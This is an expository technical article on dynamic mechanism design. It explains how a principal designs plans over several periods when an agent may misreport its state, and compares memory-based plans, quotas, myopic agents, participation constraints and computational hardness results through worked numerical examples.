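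It also matters who can pay. If only the principal can pay, she has to compensate the agent for accepting a₂ in s₂. To take a₁ after every report of s₁ and a₂ after every report of s₂, she must pay 1 after a report of s₂, which reduces her value to ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5. Combining smaller payments with a smaller chance of a₁ does not beat the 0.8 she earns by ignoring the reports, so ignoring them is again her best plan.

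The program can restrict payments to any range. To keep the payment after h and s between a lower and an upper limit, the principal requires y(h, s) to be at least z(h, s) times the lower limit and at most z(h, s) times the upper limit. These constraints are linear because the limits are fixed numbers. Setting both limits to zero forbids payments.

An agent may care less about the future, valuing each period at a fraction δ of the one before. The principal then only has to multiply later terms in the agent's value by the appropriate power of δ. When δ = 0, the agent is myopic, and a much faster method exists.

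### Plans without randomisation

A company may not want to decide by lottery whether a research group gets more staff. To exclude lotteries, Zhang and Conitzer add an unknown c(h, s, a) that can only be 0 or 1. In each situation, these unknowns must add up to 1 over the actions, and each x(h, s, a) can be no larger than the corresponding c(h, s, a), so only one action can have a positive probability.

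Ruling out randomisation turns the linear program into a mixed-integer program, which is usually much harder to solve. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved that finding the best deterministic mechanism is hard even with two agents. *Automated mechanism design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) considers a single agent, where the problem can also be NP-hard. Finding the best plan without randomisation can therefore be intractable even with one period and one agent.

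The contrast also appears in a sales problem from *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014). A company sells a customer one phone now and another in three years. The customer knows what the first phone is worth to them, but has only a probability distribution for the value of the second. The best deterministic scheme asks for the customer's current valuation and then quotes a price for each phone. Finding the best pair of prices for every possible answer is strongly NP-hard, but becomes tractable if the two valuations are independent or if the current valuation can take only a fixed number of values. If the seller may randomise, they can use a linear program to find the best scheme in polynomial time, for any fixed number of periods and buyers.

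These results describe the worst case. Zhang and Conitzer point out that practical problems often have structure that commercial solvers can exploit, so a company might still find its best deterministic plan in reasonable time.

### When the agent can refuse to take part

So far the agent has had to accept the plan. If the principal values payments and nothing limits them, she can demand any sum, so her best value is infinite. The standard remedy is a *participation constraint*, which guarantees the agent at least what it would get by staying out. Zhang and Conitzer set this outside value to zero.

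Their program can handle two versions. *Overall participation* requires the agent's expected total, calculated before it learns the first state, to be at least zero:

Σₛ u(∅, s) ≥ 0.

This suits an agent that can turn down the arrangement at the start but can't leave later. *Dynamic participation* requires u(h, s) ≥ 0 for every history and state, so that the agent never wants to leave.

Suppose a plan gives the agent 4 in the first year and −3 in the second. The total is 1, so the plan satisfies overall participation. But the agent would take the 4 and leave, so the plan violates dynamic participation. A plan that gives −3 first and 4 second satisfies both, so the order matters only if the agent can leave.

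The principal can avoid the stricter requirement if she can take a deposit from the agent. *Dynamic Reward Design* notes that the literature commonly assumes she can make this deposit large enough that the agent never gains by leaving and forfeiting it. She then has to satisfy the participation constraint only in the first period. If the agent has *limited liability*, she cannot charge it a deposit, so she must make it worthwhile for the agent to stay in every period.

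### Public states and an agent that may quit

Even when nobody can lie, a planner may have to keep agents from leaving. *Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) introduces this problem with a ride-hailing company that tracks its drivers' locations through an app and decides which ride to offer each one. The company knows the state and has a good idea of what drivers want, but it can't make them stay. Drivers dislike trips to isolated areas and pick-ups from bars at closing time, and a driver who gets too many of these rides will sign off.

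The model is an MDP with separate rewards for the principal and the agent. In every situation, the agent's expected reward from then on must be at least zero. The principal may prefer to let the agent go, so she has an action that ends the process and gives both sides nothing.

The same mathematics applies when the principal wants to keep someone out. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2022) gives the example of discouraging young people from joining a gang that they could not later leave. The principal wants the expected value of membership never to rise above zero. Reversing the sign of the young person's rewards turns this into the original problem.

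Ordinary backward induction doesn't solve this problem, because the agent may accept a loss now in return for a reward later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's shift is equally likely to begin with a trip to an isolated area or in the city centre. The isolated trip is worth 2 to the company and −1 to the driver, and it ends in the city centre. There the company can assign an ordinary ride, worth 1 to the company and 0 to the driver, or a lucrative one, worth 0 to the company and 1 to the driver.

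A driver accepts the isolated trip only if the lucrative ride is certain to follow. If the company remembers who made the trip, it can give the lucrative ride to those drivers and the ordinary ride to the others, and earn ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. If its policy depends only on the driver's present location, it must either give everyone in the centre the lucrative ride and earn 1, or give some of them the ordinary ride, lose the isolated trips, and earn at most 0.5.

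Restricting the planner to policies without memory or without randomisation can lose everything the best policy would earn. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer give one example in which the best policy earns ½ but any policy without memory earns nothing, and another in which any policy without randomisation earns nothing. They also show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, by reducing the knapsack problem to it.

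If the agent could refuse only once, at the start, the principal would face a *constrained MDP* with a single limit on an expected total. *Planning with Participation Constraints* notes that such problems always have a best policy that ignores the history, and that linear programming can find it.

To solve the problem when the agent can quit at any time, both papers use a curve for each state, called a *Pareto frontier*. For each amount u that the principal might promise the agent from that state on, the curve gives fₛ(u), the most she can earn while keeping the promise. The curve contains everything she needs to know about the future from that state.

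*Planning with Participation Constraints* computes the curves from the last state back to the first. For each action, the algorithm divides the promised amount among the possible next states, always choosing the state where giving the agent more reduces the principal's payoff least. It then combines the curves for the different actions, allowing for randomisation, and removes the part where the agent would get less than zero.

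Each curve is made of straight pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially from one state to the next. The algorithm keeps only the points where a curve crosses evenly spaced levels. This lets it find a policy within ε of the best in time proportional to mn³ log n / ε, where n is the number of states and m is the total number of actions.

The exact method is also fast in some special cases, such as when the number of periods is fixed or when each state has at most one action that does not end the process. An employer screening online workers faces the second kind of problem, because after each test it can accept the worker, reject them or ask for another test, and only another test continues the process. Tests take time, and a worker who has failed several may give up. With a limit of N tests, the algorithm finds the best screening policy in time proportional to N⁴ log N.

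Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer found the first exact algorithm that always runs in polynomial time, settling an open question. To decide how to act, the principal needs each curve only at u = 0, where the agent is just willing to stay, and at the points that are best for particular weightings of the two parties' rewards, so the algorithm does not compute the whole curves. It finds the pieces around zero by binary search over the weights. The search takes polynomially many steps because the slopes of two neighbouring pieces cannot be arbitrarily close.

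The algorithm also compresses the history into a single number, the weight that the plan currently gives to the agent's rewards. The weight starts at zero, so at first the principal considers only her own rewards. When the agent would otherwise quit, the plan randomises between two actions, and the weight may rise depending on which is chosen. At all other times, the plan chooses its action without randomising and leaves the weight unchanged. In the ride-hailing example, such a weight is enough to distinguish a driver who is owed a good ride from one who isn't.

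Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer extend the method to an infinite horizon with discounting. Its running time then depends on log(1/ε), so each extra decimal place of accuracy adds about the same number of periods to the calculation. In the earlier approximation algorithm for finite horizons, each extra decimal place multiplied the bound on the running time by ten.

No comparable algorithm exists for agents that can lie over a long horizon, unless P = NP. Both papers attribute the difference to the agent's lack of private information in the quitting problem. In the constraints, an agent that quits gets zero under any plan, while an agent that lies gets whatever the plan gives after a different report. Improving the plan for one state may therefore create a reason to lie in another, so the principal cannot optimize the plan for each state separately.

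When the state is public, the principal knows the agent's state and needs to track only the one amount she has promised it. A single amount is no longer enough when the state is hidden, because the same continuation of the plan is worth different amounts to agents in different true states. The continuation has to reward an honest agent without also rewarding one that reached the same record by lying. The principal must therefore control a separate value for every state the agent might be in, and the curve becomes a surface with as many dimensions as there are states.

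## Why the best plan must remember earlier reports

In the one-period example, the principal earns 0.8 by always taking a₂. She would earn 1.0 if the agent told the truth, but an honest report of s₂ leads her to take a₂, which is worth nothing to the agent. With no payments or later periods, she cannot reward the agent for honesty. With a second period, she can reward an honest report with a later action.

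### Paying for the truth with a later action

Suppose in the second period the principal doesn't care which action she takes, while the agent again values a₁ at 1 and a₂ at 0 in both states. The principal can let the first report determine her action in each period.

| First report | Action in period 1 | Action in period 2 | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | a₂ | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| s₂ | a₂ | a₁ | 0 + 1 = 1 |

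The agent gets 1 whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. The principal takes her preferred first-period action in both states and earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.0, the full truthful benchmark. The second-period action has the same effect as charging the agent 1 for a₁. Zhang and Conitzer similarly describe research on repeated allocation without money, where people can give up what they would have received later in exchange for what they receive now.

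A memoryless plan, whose action depends only on the time and the current report, cannot do this. In the second period the agent would choose its favourite action from that period's menu, whatever it had reported in the first. The second period would therefore give it no reason to be honest in the first, and the principal would again get 0.8.

In an ordinary MDP, the principal can ignore the history. With a strategic agent, she treats two histories that end in the same state differently because the agent's first report depended on how it expected her to treat them. By the second period, she has no other reason to do so. Likewise, as *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) points out, a principal can punish an agent for an earlier action only if her policy keeps track of that action.

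Deferred rewards usually lower the principal's payoff. Suppose taking a₁ in the second period lowers it by k. She does this after every report of s₂, which is half the time, so her expected payoff is 1 − k/2. The reward is worth giving as long as k is below 0.4. But once the agent has reported s₂, she would prefer not to give the reward, so the plan depends on her commitment to give it.

The reward is also worth less to an impatient agent. Suppose the agent values the second period at a fraction δ of the first. Getting a₁ later is then worth only δ, so the principal can't take a₁ for certain after a report of s₁ without tempting the agent to lie in s₂. Her best plan takes a₁ with probability δ after that report, which makes both reports worth δ to the agent. The principal then earns 0.8 + 0.2δ, which is 0.9 when δ = 0.5.

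In the last period, the planner has no later action with which to reward an honest report. This caused the difficulty in the two-year company example, where the company wanted to expand the group in the second year only if that year was bad. Adding a third year can solve the problem if the company doesn't care about the group's size that year but the group still wants to expand. The company can then offer one expansion over the last two years, in year two if the group reports a bad year and in year three if it reports a good one. After a good first year, the company earns the full 6.7 instead of the 6.6 it got by ignoring the second report.

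### How much a memoryless plan can lose

In the running example, memory raises the principal's value from 0.8 to 1.0. Zhang and Conitzer prove that for any ε > 0, there is a problem in which the best memoryless plan earns at most ε times what the best plan earns.

The following example proves this. There are n equally likely states and n actions, one matching each state. The state stays the same in both periods, whatever the principal does.

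| | Principal's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0 for any action | 2 if the action matches the state, otherwise 0 |
| Period 2 | 1 if the action matches the state, otherwise 0 | 1 if the action does not match the state, otherwise 0 |

The principal asks for the state in period 1 and takes the matching action in both periods, ignoring anything the agent says in period 2. An honest agent gets 2 + 0 = 2. An agent that lies in period 1 gets the wrong action twice, which is worth 0 + 1 = 1. Honesty is strictly better, so this plan doesn't rely on ties. The principal earns 1.

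A memoryless plan has to rely on the report in period 2, when the agent wants a mismatch. Let π(j, i) be the probability that the plan takes action i in period 2 after a report of j. In state i, the agent sends whichever report makes action i least likely. The smallest of these probabilities cannot exceed their average over the n possible reports, so the principal's expected value is

(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ π(j, i) ≤ (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ π(j, i) = (1/n²) × n = 1/n.

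The double sum equals n because the action probabilities after each of the n reports add up to 1. The principal can reach 1/n by always taking the same action. With 100 states, the best memoryless plan therefore earns 0.01 and the best plan earns 1. The truthful-report plan earns nothing, because the agent can always report a wrong state in period 2.

The theorem and this example also cover myopic agents. A myopic agent reports honestly in period 1 because it wants the immediate payoff of 2.

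Zhang and Conitzer's example for patient agents does not work, although the theorem is correct. In the example, the principal wants to match the state in period 1 and is indifferent in period 2. The agent wants a mismatch in both periods, and every initial state leads to state 1. Their plan matches the first report in period 1, then takes an action in period 2 meant to compensate the agent for its honesty. An honest agent gets at most 1 from this plan, but with three or more states, a liar can always get a mismatch in both periods, for a total of 2. The conference version contains the same error.

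No other plan would rescue their example. Since every initial state leads to state 1, the agent's value in period 2 depends on what it reported but not on what was true. Let wⱼ be this value after a first report of j, and now let π(j, i) be the probability of action i in period 1. Honesty in state i requires

π(i, i) − π(j, i) ≤ wᵢ − wⱼ.

When we add this up over all pairs of states, the right-hand side is zero, because every w appears as often with a plus as with a minus. The principal's value is then again at most 1/n, even with memory. Payments that depend on the report would cancel in the same way. The two-period example above avoids this problem because the agent itself wants a match in period 1, so it reveals a state that still matters to the principal in period 2.

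### Finding the best memoryless plan

A principal might still prefer a memoryless plan because it is short and easy to follow, but a good one is hard to find. Zhang and Conitzer prove that approximating the value of the best memoryless plan within a factor of 7/8 + ε is NP-hard for any ε > 0, by a reduction from a satisfiability problem with one variable for each period. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a memoryless plan worth at least 90% of the best one.

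This result also holds for myopic agents, even though an efficient algorithm can find the best plan for them when memory is allowed. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) finds the same contrast in a related model where the agent's actions are hidden. A policy that uses the history can reward the agent for reaching a state by the route the principal prefers, while a memoryless policy treats all routes to that state alike. Finding a memoryless policy within a certain constant factor of the best one is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy that uses the history.

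### Limiting how often the agent can make each claim

Economists have studied a simple kind of memory, a count of past reports. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) considers many independent copies of the same decision. Each participant must make each claim about as often as it is expected to be true. Someone who exaggerates on one decision then has fewer strong claims left for the others.

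One of their examples is a vote between two people who may care weakly or strongly about the outcome. With a single vote, both would always claim to care strongly. With two votes, the organiser can allow each person one strong claim, which gives both a reason to say honestly which vote matters more to them. An earlier version of the idea comes from Robert Townsend, who in 1982 studied insurance for a person with an uncertain income. Limiting how many times the person can claim a low income leads to nearly efficient insurance.

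The running example shows how such a quota can help a principal. Suppose she faces K independent copies of the one-period problem, with K even, and the agent must report s₁ in exactly half of them. The agent will get a₁ exactly K/2 times whichever copies it reports as s₁, so it loses nothing by being as honest as the quota allows. It has to misreport only when the true number of s₁ states differs from K/2.

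| Linked decisions (K) | Expected forced misreports | Principal's average value per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.869 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.972 |
| 400 | 8.0 | 0.986 |

Linking even two decisions earns her more than the 0.8 she gets by ignoring the reports. Quadrupling the number of decisions from 100 to 400 halves the share of forced misreports from 4% to 2%. This agrees with Jackson and Sonnenschein's general result that the share is of order 1/√K for K decisions.

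Their theorem concerns decision rules that are efficient for the participants themselves. With only one participant, such a rule would just give the agent whatever it wants, and no quota would be needed. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, cover rules that serve a principal with other aims. They show that quotas can implement a rule almost perfectly, as the number of decisions grows, if and only if the rule is *cyclically monotone*. This means that the agent cannot raise its total value by swapping its honest reports among different decisions. In the running example, the condition is

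vᴬ(s₁, a₁) + vᴬ(s₂, a₂) ≥ vᴬ(s₁, a₂) + vᴬ(s₂, a₁).

Both sides equal 1, so the condition just holds. If the agent valued a₁ slightly more in s₂ than in s₁, it would use its claims of s₁ when the state was actually s₂. Cyclical monotonicity is also the condition under which payments can make the agent honest in a single decision, so with enough independent copies of the decision, quotas can replace payments. When the condition fails, linking the decisions doesn't help, even if the principal can also use payments.

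With more than two possible claims, a quota can cause more lies than it requires. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, give an example with three decisions and three types, A, B and C, each of which the agent must report once. If its true types are A, A and B, it can meet the quota with one lie by reporting A, C and B. But if being treated as C when it is really A is very bad for the agent, it will report A, B and C instead, which takes two lies. This corrects a bound in the 2007 paper, although the share of lies still goes to zero as the number of decisions grows.

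Ball and Kattwinkel also calculate that if a doctor must prescribe one of three medications to each of 200 patients under a quota, on average at most 10% of patients will get the wrong one. With many patients, a quota that underestimates the need for one medication by one percentage point leads to wrong prescriptions for less than 2% of them.

Those guarantees require the principal to know roughly how often each state occurs. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, study a principal who knows what the agent wants but not how likely the states are or how they are related across decisions. She judges each plan by its worst case. When preferences are additive and sufficiently similar across decisions, she does as well by treating each decision separately as by linking them. McGovern and colleagues describe the opposite case as a principal who knows the distribution of states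 but not the agent's preferences. Frankel (2014) showed that the plans with the best worst case for this principal link the decisions, for instance through budgets or sequential quotas.

Timing matters if the decisions come in sequence. In the running example, an agent that discounts the future even slightly would prefer to have a₁ early, so it would report s₁ until its quota ran out. The principal would take a₁ throughout the first half and a₂ throughout the second, for an average of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.65, which is worse than ignoring the reports. A quota can allow for this by giving later claims less weight. Ball and Kattwinkel cite a 2016 result by Frankel that a discounted quota is exactly optimal in a repeated problem with payments, independent states and an agent whose preferences do not depend on the state.

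Simple quotas work less well when today's state affects tomorrow's. A research group that had a bad year is more likely to have another, so the order of its reports is informative as well as their number. Juan Escobar and Juuso Toikka's 2013 mechanism therefore applies statistical tests to the sequence of reports and rejects sequences that would be unlikely from an honest agent. In 2018, Yingni Guo and Johannes Hörner found that a discounted quota is not the best mechanism for repeatedly allocating a single good whose value to the agent is persistent.

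## Agents who care only about the present

Deferred rewards and quotas work because the agent cares about what the principal will do later. A *myopic agent* maximises only its value in the current period, so the principal cannot get an honest report today by promising a better action tomorrow. In the running example, the principal's value falls back to 0.8, which is what she earns by ignoring the reports.

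An agent may be myopic because it discounts the future very heavily, or because "the agent" is a series of agents who each stay for one period. Zhang and Conitzer's example is a research group with such high turnover that each researcher stays for only one period. Gan and colleagues mention the users of a ride-sharing app or an online shop. People can also behave myopically without being impatient. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, point out that some buyers don't know a seller is tracking them, and others are less able to plan ahead.

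Without payments, a plan is incentive compatible for a myopic agent if, after every history h and for every pair of states s and s′,

Σₐ π(h, s, a) · vₜᴬ(s, a) ≥ Σₐ π(h, s′, a) · vₜᴬ(s, a).

The left side is the agent's value this period if it is honest, and the right side is its value this period if it reports s′ instead. Neither side includes future value. The condition must hold separately after every history, because a myopic agent's total value at the start covers only the first period. For a patient agent, the principal can compare total values once, at the start.

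### Shared valuations do not prevent lying

A patient agent who shares the principal's valuations causes her no loss, but a myopic one can. A two-period example with invented numbers illustrates this. Two states are equally likely, and the principal and the agent value everything the same way.

| State and action | Value now | Value next period |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, invest | 0.2 | 1 |
| s₁, cash | 0.5 | 0 |
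| s₂, invest | 0.1 | 0 |
| s₂, cash | 0.6 | 0 |

The truthful-report plan invests in s₁, for a total of 1.2, and takes the cash in s₂, for 0.6. The truthful benchmark is therefore 0.9. But a myopic agent in s₁ gets 0.5 now from the cash and only 0.2 now from investing, so it reports s₂. The principal then takes the cash in both states and earns ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.55.

To find the best incentive-aware plan, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of investing after reports of s₁ and s₂. The agent wants the cash in both states, so it sends whichever report makes investing less likely. Honesty in both states therefore requires p₁ = p₂. With a common probability p, the principal earns

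½ × (0.5 + 0.7p) + ½ × (0.6 − 0.5p) = 0.55 + 0.1p.

Her best plan is to invest every time, which earns 0.65. This recovers 0.10 of the 0.35 she lost, or about 29%.

This can also happen when the agent cares somewhat about the future. If it values the next period at a fraction δ of the current one, investing in s₁ is worth 0.2 + δ to it. It prefers the cash whenever δ is below 0.3, and the principal then faces the same problem as with a fully myopic agent. When δ is above 0.3, the agent reports honestly and the principal earns the full 0.9.

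Payments still work if they are immediate. Suppose the principal charges the agent 0.3 for the cash. In s₁, the agent gets 0.2 from either action and has no reason to lie. In s₂, it gets 0.3 from the cash and only 0.1 from investing, so it tells the truth. The principal earns the full 0.9, even if she gains nothing from the payment. A charge due next period would have no effect.

### Why one step of memory is enough

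Against a myopic agent, the principal loses nothing by basing her action only on the time, the previous state and action, and the current report. Zhang and Conitzer prove this by simplifying any incentive-compatible plan to this form without lowering her value.

Two histories of the same length can differ early on but end in the same state and action. The chances of each current state are then the same after both, because they depend only on the last state and action. The agent's constraints are also the same, because they involve only current values. If the plan uses one rule for responding to reports after the first history and another after the second, either rule would keep the agent honest after either history. The principal can therefore choose the rule that gives her the higher expected total from this point on and use it after both.

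She has to copy the whole rule, including its response to each possible report. If she took the response to s₁ from one rule and the response to s₂ from the other, the agent might prefer the same response in both states and lie in one of them to get it.

She makes these replacements in the last period first and then works backward. No replacement lowers her value, and none gives the agent a reason to lie in earlier periods, because a myopic agent ignores later periods when it reports. When she reaches the first period, all histories that end in the same state and action lead to the same rule.

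The plan still needs the previous state and action because they determine how likely each current state is. If the current state did not depend on them, the principal would face the same problem after every history, and a memoryless plan would be good enough.

With a patient agent, the replacement could remove the reward for an earlier honest report. For example, if a company promises extra staff in year three to research groups that admit to a bad first year, it has to remember what each group reported in year one, even when two groups have identical records for year two.

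### Solving one period at a time

This result lets Zhang and Conitzer compute the best plan by a form of backward induction. In each period t, starting with the last, their algorithm first calculates what every action is worth to the principal in every state, including its effect on the future:

uₜ(s, a) = vₜᴾ(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pₜ(s, a, s′) · Uₜ₊₁(s, a, s′).

Here Uₜ₊₁(s, a, s′) is what she will earn from period t + 1 onwards if the state is then s′ and the previous state and action were s and a. The algorithm has already computed this number, which is zero after the last period.

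For each possible previous state sₚ and action aₚ, it then solves a single-period design problem in which each state s has probability Pₜ₋₁(sₚ, aₚ, s), the principal's valuation is uₜ(s, a), and the agent's valuation is just vₜᴬ(s, a). The solution specifies what the principal does after each report in period t. Conitzer and Sandholm showed how to solve this single-period problem by linear programming when the mechanism may randomise. With two states and two actions, the problem has only four unknown probabilities and two incentive constraints.

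In the investment example, the principal has nothing to decide in the second period. She gets 1 if she invested in s₁ and 0 otherwise. Adding this to the first-period values gives u₁(s₁, invest) = 1.2 and leaves the other three values unchanged. The algorithm then solves a one-period problem in which investing in s₁ is worth 1.2 to the principal and 0.2 to the agent. The principal and the agent started with the same valuations, but their interests now conflict, and the solution is to ignore the report and invest.

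The algorithm solves T · |S| · |A| of these small problems, which is 40 with two states, two actions and ten periods. (The first period has no previous state or action, so its four problems are identical and solving 37 would be enough.) The linear program for a patient agent is far larger, judging by its order of growth.

| Periods | Small programs for a myopic agent | Growth of the single program for a patient agent, \|S\|ᵀ⁺¹\|A\|ᵀ |
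|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 40 | 2,097,152 |
| 100 | 400 | about 3 × 10⁶⁰ |

The finished plan is also short. For ten periods, it needs at most 80 entries, one for each combination of period, previous state, previous action and current report. The truthful-report plan needs 20.

A principal who does not want to randomise can require a deterministic solution to each small problem. Finding one is hard in general, but with two states and two actions she has only four rules to compare for each problem.

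The method does not work for memoryless plans. They must use the same rule after every previous state and action, so the principal can no longer solve the small problems separately.

### Why the same method fails for patient agents

Sun and Nayyar (2025), in *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems*, study the reverse arrangement, in which a designer has information and sends messages to agents who then act. They also work backwards through a series of linear programs. The resulting strategy is the best one for the designer if the agents are myopic. If the agents look ahead, it still gives them the right incentives, provided that every program has a solution, but it may not be the best strategy. This is because the agents' future values enter the current incentive constraints only when the agents care about the future.

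Working backward from the last period can miss the principal's best plan when the agent is patient, as the running example with a deferred reward shows. Suppose that taking a₁ in the second period lowers the principal's payoff by 0.1. Her best plan against a patient agent promises a₁ in the second period after a first report of s₂, and earns 0.95. A backward calculation starts with the second period, where a₂ is better for her, so it always chooses a₂ there. This leaves her no way to reward an honest report in the first period, and she earns 0.8.

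Sun and Nayyar use an example with ten drivers to show how short memory reduces computation. Each day, the drivers choose between a safe road and a risky one. Only the designer knows the risky road's condition that day, but everyone learns it afterwards. On the second day, there are 2,048 possible records of the first day's road condition and the drivers' choices. Only the condition helps predict the second day, so two linear programs are enough.

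Gan and colleagues study a similar problem with a single agent and no fixed end, and describe a "phase transition". They can compute the principal's best strategy in polynomial time if the agent gives the future no weight, but once it gives the future some weight, even approximating the best strategy is NP-hard in general. One exception is an *advice-myopic* agent, which cares about its future rewards but assumes that the principal will send it no more information. Its expected future rewards then don't depend on the principal's strategy, so she can calculate them beforehand, add them to the agent's immediate rewards, and treat the agent as myopic. The computation becomes hard when the agent's choices today depend on what the principal plans to do later, which isn't true of every agent that cares about the future.

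*Learning to Lead* (2025) studies a principal who has to learn how to deal with a non-myopic agent. Computing the most she could earn from that agent would require optimising over every learning algorithm she might use, so the paper compares her earnings with the most she could earn if the agent were myopic, which is a much easier case.

### Using earlier reports against the agent

A myopic agent doesn't consider how the principal will later use its report. She can therefore ask for information when nothing is at stake and use it when making decisions that matter.

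Suppose the running example has an extra period before the decision, in which neither party cares which action she takes. The state is equally likely to be s₁ or s₂ in the extra period, and it stays the same in the next with probability 0.9. As before, the agent wants a₁ in both states at the real decision, so its report then is useless to her. But a myopic agent has no reason to lie in the extra period. If it reports s₁ in that period, she takes a₁ at the real decision and earns 0.9 on average. If it reports s₂, she takes a₂ and earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 on average. Her overall average is 0.93, compared with 0.8 without the earlier report.

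The value of an old report depends on how well it predicts the current state. If the state never changed, she would earn the full 1.0. If it stayed the same with probability 2/7 to 5/7, a₂ would be at least as good for her as any other action whatever the agent had reported, so the report would be worth nothing. Below 2/7, the report would be useful again, because she could expect the state to have changed.

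Zhang and Conitzer use the same idea in an example like the earlier one with n states, except that nothing is at stake in the first period. In the second, the agent again wants an action that does not match the state, but the principal can use the first report to match the state and earn 1, compared with at most 1/n without memory. By then the agent would like to take back its first report but cannot. Their definition of incentive compatibility for myopic agents therefore considers only present and future lies. A definition that also covered past lies would rule out this plan.

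A patient agent would foresee how its report would be used, so in the example with the extra period it would report s₁ at the start whatever the state was. The principal would then always take a₁ and earn 0.5, which is less than the 0.8 she gets by ignoring the reports. A slight concern for the future is enough to cause this, because the agent gives up nothing by lying in the extra period. In the investment example, by contrast, the agent's behaviour changed only when δ reached 0.3. A principal who is unsure whether her agent is myopic should therefore be wary of plans that collect information for later use when the agent gives up nothing by lying. Waiting a long time before using a report can make an agent that discounts the future act as if it were myopic, but only if lying makes the agent worse off at the time it reports.

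The plan also relies on an indifferent agent to tell the truth. If the agent reported at random in the extra period, she would learn nothing. She could not fix this with a payment in that period, because the agent would value the payment equally in both states. To make honesty strictly better, she needs something the agent values differently in the two states, as in the earlier two-period example, where it gained 2 from an action that matched the state.

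### Prices that depend on past purchases

Shops face the same choice when they decide whether to use a customer's purchase history, since each purchase is a kind of report. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) analyses a seller who commits to a pricing policy for customers who visit twice. As an invented example, suppose half the customers value the product at 10 and half at 6, and it costs nothing to produce. Charging everyone 6 on both visits earns 12 per customer, while charging everyone 10 earns an average of 10 per customer.

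If the customers are myopic, the seller can do better by charging 10 on the first visit and then offering a price of 6 to anyone who refused. Customers with the higher valuation pay 10 twice and the others pay 6 once, for an average of 13. But if the customers look ahead, those with the higher valuation refuse the first offer and wait for the lower price, so the same policy earns only 6.

No other policy based on purchase history would help against customers who look ahead. Acquisti and Varian show that the best such policy that treats the two groups differently earns the average of the two fixed-price revenues, which is 11 here. One of the two fixed prices always earns at least that much.

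Compared with the fixed price, starting at 10 and then offering 6 earns the seller 1 more if every customer is myopic and 6 less if none is. The policy therefore earns more than the fixed price only if more than 6/7 of customers, about 86%, are myopic. At a share of 80% it would earn 11.6, less than the fixed price.

Sellers who cannot commit have a further problem, because they will be tempted to use whatever they learn. This makes agents reluctant to reveal information, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) finds that a principal can reduce it by contracting with many agents at once. She then has a reason to keep her promises to agents who have already revealed their information, because the others would stop revealing theirs if she broke them.

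When the seller cannot commit to prices in advance, myopic buyers do not always help the seller. Patel and colleagues study two sales to a buyer whose valuation is fixed and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When more than about 63% of buyers look ahead, making a few more of them myopic reduces the seller's revenue. Myopic buyers refuse only when the price exceeds their valuation, so adding them makes every refusal a more convincing sign that the price is too high. Buyers who look ahead therefore refuse more often to get a lower price in the second sale.

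## Long horizons: why exact planning becomes intractable and when it does not

The principal can plan for a hundred periods against a myopic agent by solving a few hundred small programs. If the agent is patient, she has only the linear program, which grows exponentially with the horizon. But in each period she needs only the action for the history that has occurred, and a short computer program might be able to compute it.

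Zhang and Conitzer prove that when the horizon can be arbitrarily long and the agent is patient, approximating the principal's best value within a factor of 7/8 + ε is NP-hard for any ε > 0. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within 10% of that value.

### A logic puzzle as a planning problem

The proof shows that anyone who could solve the principal's problem could also solve MAX-SAT, a well-known hard problem. A MAX-SAT problem has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". The goal is to choose values for the variables that satisfy as many clauses as possible.

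In Zhang and Conitzer's construction, each clause is a state, each variable is a period, and the two actions are "true" and "false". The starting clause is drawn uniformly at random, and the agent sees it but the principal doesn't. In period t, the principal sets the variable xₜ. If this satisfies the clause, she earns 1 and the process moves to an extra state where she can earn nothing more. Otherwise, the state stays the same. The agent values every action at 1 minus the principal's value, so their interests are exactly opposed.

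This example uses the clauses (x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂). It has two periods and four states, including the extra one. The table gives what the principal earns in each period if the clause doesn't hold yet.

| Clause | x₁ true | x₁ false | x₂ true | x₂ false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁: x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c₂: not x₁ or x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c₃: not x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If she ignores the reports, she has four possible sequences of actions. Setting x₂ to true fails c₃, whatever she does with x₁. Setting x₂ to false fails c₂ if x₁ is true and c₁ if x₁ is false. Every sequence fails exactly one clause, so each earns 2/3.

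With true reports, she could choose the variables to suit the clause and earn 1. But if she runs the truthful-report plan and earns each 1 as early as possible, the agent can get either action in either period by choosing its reports. Every clause has some sequence of actions that does not satisfy it, so she earns nothing.

### Why the best plan ignores the reports

The best value is 2/3 only if no plan that uses the reports does better. To prove that none does, let B be the most the principal can earn without using the reports, and consider any plan that uses them. Suppose the agent reports c₁ in every period, whatever the true state. The principal's actions then depend only on this constant report and her own randomisation. She could have taken the same actions without hearing from the agent, so she earns at most B.

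The agent may have a better strategy than this. But the two parties' totals always add up to the number of periods, so anything better for the agent is worse for her. A patient agent can therefore keep her to B or less, whatever her plan. She can guarantee herself B by ignoring the reports.

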